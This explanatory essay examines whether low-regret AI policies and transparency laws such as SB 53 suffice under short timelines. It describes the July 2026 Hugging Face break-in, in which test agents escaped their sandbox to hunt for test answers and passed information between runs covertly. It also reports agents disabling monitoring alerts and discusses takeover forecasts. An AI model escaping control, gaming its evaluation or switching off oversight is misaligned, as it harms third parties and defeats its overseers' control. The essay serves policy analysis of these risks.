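# Are Low-Regret AI Policies Adequate if Transformative AI Arrives Within a Few Years?

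## What are low-regret AI policies, and why might they fall short?

A low-regret AI policy is a measure that has few drawbacks, or brings benefits anyway, if the forecast that motivated it proves wrong. Common examples are rules that make AI companies publish their safety procedures, systems for reporting accidents, and government offices with the staff to test new models. These measures appeal mainly because a government can adopt them without first settling when very powerful AI will arrive, and people who study that question disagree by decades. The worry is that if such AI arrives soon, a government that has adopted only low-regret measures will have done too little.

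The idea predates AI policy. Climate economists call a measure "no-regrets" when its side benefits, such as lower energy bills and cleaner local air, cover its cost even without counting its effect on the climate. "No-regret" is stricter than "low-regret", since a low-regret measure may still lose a little money if the forecast is wrong. Regret here means the difference between the outcome of the choice someone made and the outcome of the best choice given what actually happened. If a town buys sandbags and the river stays low, its regret is the price of the sandbags. If the river rises four metres, its regret is the extra damage it suffers because it didn't build a proper flood wall, which could be the loss of most of the town. Sandbags still count as a low-regret purchase because the term covers only the case where the flood never comes.

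Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. People with "short timelines" think it will probably arrive within about five years.

### Clark's two lists

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, raised the problem in his newsletter in March 2025. Clark, in *Import AI 405*, listed four things he had been advocating:

- independent organisations that measure and evaluate AI systems
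- government monitoring of the economy for changes that AI causes
- investment in chip manufacturing and electricity generation
- more investment in the security of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models

He called these four minimal "no regret" actions, useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030, 2035 or 2040. He then asked whether they would suffice if powerful AI arrived at the end of 2026 or in 2027, and answered "almost certainly not".

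Clark described what someone who took the short timeline seriously might do, and the drawbacks of each step if the timeline were wrong, but he did not spell out how low-regret policies would fall short. One step was to tighten security at the leading companies so much that working there became unpleasant. That would guard against hackers and disloyal staff, but over a long period it would slow progress, and companies might tire of it and abandon it. Another was to make third-party testing compulsory before a model's release. Companies were then doing this testing voluntarily. Clark expected friction and a political backlash, and saw a preview of both in the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. He also considered dramatising particular misuses of AI to get politicians' attention. If those misuses never happened, the public would discount later warnings, and it would be worse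 if the demonstrations inspired someone to misuse AI.

Security is on both lists. A moderate amount is worthwhile under any forecast, while an extreme amount makes sense only to someone fairly sure that the danger is close. So whether a policy is low-regret can depend on how far it is taken.

The people who distinguish low-regret policies from regrettable ones have also shifted their positions. In May 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported Clark's prediction of a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one of the policies on Clark's regrettable list. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed compulsory third-party testing for models above a threshold of computing power and said the government should be able to block the release of those that present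 unacceptable risks. He argued that part of the forecast had come true, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity.

Amodei's scheme, which he modelled on the regulation of aircraft, comes close to licensing. Under licensing, a company may not train or release a model until an authority, or a body it approves, has given permission. A pause halts the development of more capable AI, either temporarily or until stated conditions hold. Marina Favaro and Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, noted that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development without fully halting it. The term came into wider use in July 2026 through *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, including Clark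 and Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but did not yet ask it to slow anything down.

### The Institute for Progress package

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published the fullest low-regret package so far on 6 August 2026, just over a week after the employees' statement. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) started from that statement and made 23 recommendations on automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. They found good evidence that companies are moving quickly towards it, but much less evidence about how far it would speed up progress or how dangerous that would be.

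They thought preparation worthwhile all the same, for two reasons. The risks could be serious, and a frightened public could push politicians into bad policy, such as broad bans on new data centres. In a shorter version for the blog Noahpinion, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they added that they were not certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. That uncertainty is why they wanted measures that nobody would have to regret, and they set five criteria for choosing them. A near-term measure should:

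1. aim only at AI development work that might cause serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. be cheap, or pay off in other ways, if automated AI R&D and its risks never amount to much;
4. put no systematic handicap on the more cautious companies and countries;
5. create no new regulatory machinery that someone is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

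The third criterion is the actual test for low regret. The others rule out more policies, and the fifth reflects a worry about government that many advocates of stronger rules feel less strongly.

The recommendations fall into seven areas: transparency about automated AI R&D, the government's capacity to understand and respond to it, a strategy for managing its risks, technology for verifying how other parties use their AI chips, resilience to AI-driven disruption, a longer American lead over China, and groundwork for international cooperation. To build government capacity, IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, at least $84 million a year. CAISI would also get a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official and the power to place its staff inside frontier companies. To improve resilience,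 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would spend $80 million a year on early warning of new pathogens, by adding broad genetic sequencing to the monitoring of travellers, wastewater and clinics. This is an especially clear example of a low-regret measure, because it would help against a natural outbreak even if AI progress stalled.

Other items pass the test less easily. Two recommendations would have Congress secure more electricity for data centres and make them easier to build, similar to an item on Clark's 2025 list. This is ordinary infrastructure policy if AI progress is slow, but if progress is fast, it gives more computing power to the companies whose acceleration is the concern. Fist and colleagues argue that a longer lead over China would let American companies move some of that computing power into safety research, but the companies would have to choose to do so or be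 made to.

Fist and colleagues deliberately leave several measures out of their recommendations. They want companies to publish figures on how far they have automated their own research, but they recommend against legally requiring it. They want CAISI to write guidelines that include thresholds for unacceptable risk. Under their version of pacing, if a threshold were breached, the government and companies would consider shifting resources away from automated AI R&D. But they do not argue that today's automation justifies such a shift, or ask anyone to commit to particular guidelines. They see the main value in having government and industry plan for the "day after" an explosion in capabilities. They support the transparency provisions of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, and treat its wider regulatory provisions as outside their scope. None of the 23 recommendations would give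 an authority the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

### Agreement between rival forecasters

People who agree on little else about AI support measures of this kind. The scenario *AI 2027* and the essay *AI as Normal Technology* both appeared in April 2025, and readers came to treat them as opposites. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will radically transform the world within a decade or so. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, predicts gradual change of the kind that electricity and the internet brought. That November the two groups wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) for the magazine Asterisk. In it they gave their dates for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, only faster and cheaper. The median estimates of the three *AI 2027* authors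 were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

The two groups agreed on a good deal of policy. Both thought that frontier developers should have to be open about their safety measures, that independent auditors should evaluate systems during and at the end of training, that whistleblowers should have stronger protection, and that governments should build the expertise to follow the industry. They also wanted governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI inside a company without outsiders knowing. The independent audits are close to the third-party testing that Clark had classed as a regrettable action, although Kapoor and colleagues did not say whether the law should require them.

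This is good evidence that the measures make sense on very different forecasts, but weak evidence that they suffice on the shortest timelines. Two groups with opposite expectations can agree only on measures that both expectations justify, and their list includes neither licensing nor a pause. When the article was written, everyone involved also expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did then, with AI unable to discover new science independently. By August 2026, Fist and colleagues were describing AI's breakthroughs in mathematics as regular events.

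### Worth having, and enough

It is easy to confuse whether each measure is worth having with whether all of them together are enough. A defender shows that incident reporting is cheap and useful, and considers the matter settled. A critic points out that a report cannot stop a dangerous model, and sounds as though she wants to repeal the reporting rule. Both could be right about the facts, since a rule can be useful without being enough.

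In 2025, Clark called his four measures very useful and, a few lines later, insufficient. Anthropic had backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, but Amodei wrote in 2026 that transparency legislation, chip export controls and data collection on jobs "are not enough". He added that they had felt like all that was possible. Neither man is disinterested, since the rules would govern their own company and its competitors, but they are plainly right that one can support a measure and think it insufficient.

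Measures get into a low-regret package because they do little harm if the forecast fails, which leaves open the second question of how well the package would protect people if the forecast holds. IFP's five criteria set no minimum for how much a measure must reduce the danger in that case, so a package could meet all five and protect people very well or hardly at all. Fist and colleagues seem aware of this. They call their $84 million for CAISI a minimum, and say that managing a response to the automation of AI research would probably take substantially more.

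Whether a package is adequate also depends on the standard. By the weakest standard, a package is adequate if it lowers the risk at all. Nearly any transparency law would pass, because it would eventually help someone notice a hazard. Under this standard, asking whether a package is enough is the same as asking whether it is worth having.

A much stricter standard is that the package must reduce the risk to a level society would tolerate. Regulators hold aircraft to this standard, and they do not let an unsafe plane fly just because an inspection has made it slightly safer. It is hard to apply to AI because we have no agreed tolerable level and no good way to measure how much risk remains. The thresholds that IFP wants CAISI to draw up would be a start.

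Third, a package could be adequate if it preserves a government's ability to act later. Supporters usually defend low-regret packages on this ground. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, compared the world to the driver of a car with an accelerator, no brake and few instruments, and he welcomed the IFP proposals as a way to add pedals and sensors. By this standard, the measures need not make anyone much safer today, but they must leave a government able to see the danger coming while there is still time to respond, with working tools and the legal power to use them. A package can provide the warning without the tools or the legal power. Most of IFP's recommendations would improve monitoring or help design ways to slow or stop AI development, but later legislation would have to grant the authority to use them. Favaro and Clark point out that earlier arms control regimes took decades to build,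 and they doubt that AI will allow as long. Whether a government can still act later therefore depends on how soon transformative AI arrives and how many years the government needs to turn a warning into a rule that works.

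## What do today's transparency and reporting laws require, and what did they catch in 2026?

Governments usually rely on transparency laws to get the warnings on which they base new rules. These laws require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and test results and to report incidents, but they don't let the state block a model. California passed the first American one, SB 53, in 2025. New York and Illinois followed with laws that take effect in January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules for the most capable models. Only the Californian and European rules were in force when AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

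### What developers must publish and report

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the law's duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It must also cover internal deployment, the company's use of its models in its own operations. With each new release, the company must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk. Every three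 months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

The law does not specify how safe a model has to be. The company sets its own thresholds and precautions in writing, and the state can penalise it for not following them.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Only the attorney general can sue over violations, for at most $1 million each. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the late changes.

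SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An analysis for a California Assembly committee described SB 53's approach as "very light-touch".

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with amendments that aligned it more closely with SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the scope of the two laws as largely identical. However, New York kept a shorter reporting deadline. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives it as 72 hours and lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

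The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compared the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and found that all three require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois's SB 315 also requires companies to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. No other American jurisdiction required this when Dunne (2026) surveyed the field in July for *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. The audits will be annual and start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

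The EU's AI Act covers more models than California's law because its threshold is a tenth as high. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to comply. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's safety chapter.

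The EU is also the only one of these jurisdictions that can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, although the Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue over $500 million | Large frontier developers, with revenue over $500 million | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations |
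| What the public sees | Safety framework, plus a report with each new model | Safety framework | Mostly summaries; the full documents go to the AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
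| Power to stop a model | None | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |

### How disclosure could lower the risk

Publishing a document makes a model safer only if someone reads it and then does something that changes how the company behaves. This could happen in several ways.

The most direct approach is to hold a company to its own promises. Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it will not use a new model internally until outside testers have checked whether the model evades monitoring. If the developer skips the check, California's attorney general can sue, even though no law required the check itself. This works only if the promise is specific enough to break. A company that promises only to consider suitable precautions can hardly break that promise, and since the state doesn't punish weak promises, a careful lawyer will recommend vague wording. A company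 can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Someone also has to notice the breach. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois audits are an attempt to fix this. The penalty also has to be large enough to matter to the company. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the annual revenue at which SB 53's main duties begin, and a far smaller share of the leading developers' revenue.

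Customers, journalists and employees can put pressure on a company without going to court, but they need information to tell careful companies from careless ones, and customers also need an alternative supplier. SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks and release reports, though they may redact trade secrets and security details. Incident reports and summaries about internal use are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, Cal OES will produce an annual report on incidents, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, so a hospital choosing between two AI suppliers could not use it to find out which one had the accidents.

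Staff are better informed, but the law's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility, in part by dropping contractors. An engineer who finds a problem outside her job has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

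A report can also warn the government, but this helps only if the event counts as reportable, the report arrives in time, and the officials who receive it understand it and can do something useful in response. Cal OES can pass a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and it could alert utilities or hospitals to a new kind of attack, but SB 53 doesn't give Cal OES the power to make the developer change anything.

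Disclosure may also supply evidence for a better law later, which is the main rationale SB 53's sympathisers give. Scott Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. They propose letting companies design their own precautions, making them disclose the evidence, having public bodies check it, and legislating again with better information. This approach requires a steady supply of comparable incidents. Lawmakers can learn with the least harm from small, frequent accidents, but SB 53 mainly collects reports of enormous ones.

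### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, one already public and the other an internal research prototype. It had reduced or switched off their usual safety restrictions, because refusals would have hidden how well the models could hack.

OpenAI meant the test environment to be isolated, but the agents found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy server connecting it to the internet. According to the California Assembly's background paper *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the agents inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold the test answers. They obtained credentials, combined several vulnerabilities and got into part of the platform's live systems. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

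No human directed any of this. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, testified at a legislative hearing that agents in separate test runs had improvised a way to pass information to one another through software in the test environment (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). California later said that about 700 agents took part in the attack. METR reviewed the agents' behaviour in August and concluded that they had mainly been trying to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

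The damage was small for an intrusion of this size. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI told the public about it on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help investigate and brought in outside researchers who would publish their own findings.

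Anthropic's representative told the hearing that OpenAI's announcement had prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 logs of its own tests. The search found three cases in which its Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations. The cause was more mundane than at OpenAI. An outside contractor running the test had left the internet connection open, although Claude's instructions said there was none, and the targets had names much like those of the fictional companies in the exercise. Anthropic published this on 30 July, and Meta disclosed a similar incident at about the same time. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed these incidents at firms other than OpenAI.

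### Why SB 53 required no report

Two committees of the California Assembly held that hearing on 10 August. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Jonathan Snow, the deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, whether any reports had come in through the state's SB 53 portal. Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He had already acknowledged that the state knew about the incidents from voluntary public disclosure, not legally required reports.

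He didn't say which part of the threshold he meant. The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

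OpenAI plainly lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, but the clause on loss of control does not apply because nobody was hurt. Nobody reported a theft of weights either. The clause on catastrophic risk comes closer to applying. The law's definition of such a risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control, and the latter fairly describes what happened. But the definition also requires that a single incident contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Earlier in the hearing, Bauer-Kahan had criticised this wording for leaving "gaping holes" in what the state would learn about a serious cyberattack.

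The deception clause is harder to dismiss because it requires no actual harm. OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exemption for evaluations might not apply. But a report would have been due only if the agents had deceived the company and had also materially increased the risk of a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Lawyers could argue about both conditions, and in practice the developer is the first to decide whether they were met. Lindsay told the committee that he couldn't yet classify the incident legally.

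SB 53's incident rules apply to any frontier model, including unreleased ones, and the reporting form has to ask whether an incident involved internal use, so the gap wasn't caused by one of the models being unreleased. The size threshold did matter in Anthropic's case, because one of the models in its incidents was not a frontier model. Developers may report incidents with smaller models but don't have to. Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting to cover smaller models too. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

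Even if the break-in had been reportable, OpenAI's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 24 July at the earliest, because the agents' actions on the internet began on 9 July. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly three days before that. If it had made only the mandatory report, which goes to Cal OES in confidence, Anthropic might never have checked its logs. Bauer-Kahan thought the voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

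European rules might have produced an earlier report. Under the Code of Practice, signatories must send a first report to the AI Office within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. The break-in seems to fit that wording, and the Code sets no minimum of 50 casualties for such breaches. If OpenAI knew by the time the attack ended on 13 July, its report was due by 18 July, before the public announcement. But this report too would have been confidential, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone for failing to send it.

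### Requests, bills and a lawsuit

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Because the definition says "could", a company would have to report a break-in whatever the cost of the damage, and the Hugging Face attack would clearly have qualified.

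The proposal would leave other gaps. In the autumn OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The company's new definition would not cover this because no third party lost any data. Yet a model that switches off its own supervision is arguably more worrying than one that steals a dataset. OpenAI separately asked for stronger security rules to stop models getting around internal controls, but without a matching duty to report such incidents, the state would still depend on companies to disclose them voluntarily.

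SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This required review does not cover "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk", the two definitions that mattered in July.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, thought Newsom should have signed SB 1047 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). He has a point about the reporting rule. SB 1047 defined a safety incident as one that increased the risk of critical harm, and it listed a model acting autonomously without a user's request as one way to increase that risk. OpenAI could still have argued that the break-in did not raise the risk enough, but not that it was exempt because nobody was killed or injured.

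Another proposal, a bill to create an AI Standards and Safety Commission, had passed the state Senate by 31 votes to 7 before the incident, according to the California Assembly's *SB 813* (2026) analysis. In October, lawmakers questioned company executives and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). On 10 November, Singer and colleagues still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among what California needed to secure. On 18 November, Newsom's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

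According to a statement on Capitol Releases, Wiener also joined Alex Bores, who introduced the RAISE Act, and Illinois representative Daniel Didech in asking the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves. Wiener and Bores both wrote transparency laws, so their request suggests that they did not consider those laws enough.

The office of the attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued it on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). Without waiting for new legislation, Bonta sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, both of which long predate frontier AI. The civil penalty is only $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to reach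 SB 53's maximum for one. But Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it has been open about its efforts to solve the problem. The court has yet to decide. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests, although it had told the public of only 27 such cases. If so, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures left out at least two-thirds of the cases, which came to light only through an investigation backed by subpoenas.

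Australia had a similar experience. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September. Lindsay had promised California's legislators openness in August, though OpenAI may not have known of the breach by then. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". SB 53 would not have helped, since it contains no general duty to notify a foreign government or the victim of an incident.

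### What critics and defenders can take from the case

Critics can argue that the first American transparency law produced no mandatory report of the kind of event it was written to reveal, and that a report after the fact would have come too late to help Hugging Face. Snow told the hearing that OpenAI had detected similar misbehaviour by its agents in the weeks before the attack and had not managed to fix it. A rule that covered near misses could have alerted Cal OES in June, before the attack, although the office could only have asked OpenAI to be careful.

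Defenders can answer that most of this is a drafting error. The legislature set the harm threshold too high, and it could lower it with a short amendment, which the company that caused the incident now supports. They can also say that disclosure did some good even in this case. One company's announcement led another to find intrusions it had missed for months or longer, and the evidence reached legislators within three weeks. OpenAI's public statements about safety also gave Bonta part of his lawsuit, which alleges that they were deceptive. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and say it should not be the last. One of the report's writers has since joined Cal OES and another Anthropic, so they are not entirely detached, but the events of 2026 fit their view fairly well.

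The defence is convincing as far as information goes. A better definition, a shorter deadline and independent audits would probably have given California most of the information it later got from press releases and a subpoena. But OpenAI would still have been in charge of the tests. After the break-in, it halted the evaluations, redesigned the test environment and began restarting its research runs as it became comfortable with the new security measures. Lindsay described these decisions to the legislators, who had no say in them.

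## How much time is there, and how long do AI laws take to work?

A state or country would have to pass another law to give legislators a say in how a company tests its models, and laws take time to draft, pass and enforce. Whether a new law could work before transformative AI arrives depends partly on when that happens, and serious forecasters still disagree about the date by more than twenty years.

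### What the forecasts are about

Published forecasts are hard to compare because they predict different events. Company leaders mostly talk about automating their own research. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will do all AI R&D by 2028. Clark has similarly predicted that a model will train its own successor by the end of 2028. A simple forecasting model by METR projects that AI will do over 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032.

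Automated AI research is not yet transformative AI, since a company could hand all its research to AI while hospitals and factories went on much as before. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines how quickly further progress might follow. The answer depends on the returns to research effort, r. Better AI has the same effect as a larger research staff, but new ideas also get harder to find. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because the added research effort more than makes up for the growing difficulty, and fades if r is below 1. Historical data from three subfields of AI give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI would be progressing ten times as fast about a year and a half after full automation. Possible obstacles include a shortage of data or of computing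 power for experiments, tasks that AI can't do, and training runs that last three months or more.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts both stages. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. On 10 November, all the forecasters thought this would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. A year earlier, none of the three *AI 2027* authors had a median forecast before 2030 for a similar level of ability. The new dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

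Paul Christiano makes the same assumption. He used to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. He means AI so much better than humans at almost everything that we would have very little chance of controlling it.

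Separately from his forecast of AI capability, he thought the risk that AI takes over within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. In a lecture a week earlier, reported in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he had warned of a "high risk" of takeover within three years. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems make the important decisions on Earth and people are as powerless to stop them as an ordinary citizen facing the US military.

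### The evidence that shortened the forecasts

Much of this November pessimism goes back to one investigation. Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff for about eleven weeks, ending in late October. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. METR guessed that the main cause was AI's help with the research, and was confident that growth in training compute had not caused the speedup.

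A doubling may not sound like much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what it implies about the researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Her reasoning goes like this:

1. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power that goes into training it and on the quality of the software. If computing power grows at its old rate and capabilities improve twice as fast, the software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast.
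2. Software improvements need researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the pace through labour alone takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. The easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, so the labour needed keeps growing. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

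Her result depends on a very simple model, and the measurement it uses has problems too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. The acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, or Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. IFP also noted that, as of August, independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. Mowshowitz's explanation is that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

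I think the finding is good evidence about how fast one company is moving and much weaker evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He updated strongly towards early automation of AI research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards.

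### Longer timelines

The best recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives much later dates. AI experts and people with strong forecasting records answered its questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Under the institute's demanding definition, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

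The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% and 25% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, so even this panel thinks an early arrival is a real possibility.

The panel answered six months before METR's report, and its short-term forecasts already seemed to underestimate progress. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes on the same measure. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found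 the same pattern when he scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. What the leaders expected in six months typically took six to eighteen.

That is a good reason to trust company leaders more about next year. It is a weaker reason to trust them about 2050, because an AI can beat every coding test and still do badly in occupations where nobody can easily grade the work. Kapoor and Narayanan expect change to be slow and take decades, largely because of such differences between benchmarks and jobs.

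Forecasters also change their minds faster than legislatures pass bills. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracked prominent forecasters and the prediction platform Metaculus. Most of those who changed their forecasts during 2025 moved them later, but everyone who changed theirs between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter. A government that based its timetable on the latest median would have had to revise it several times before passing a bill.

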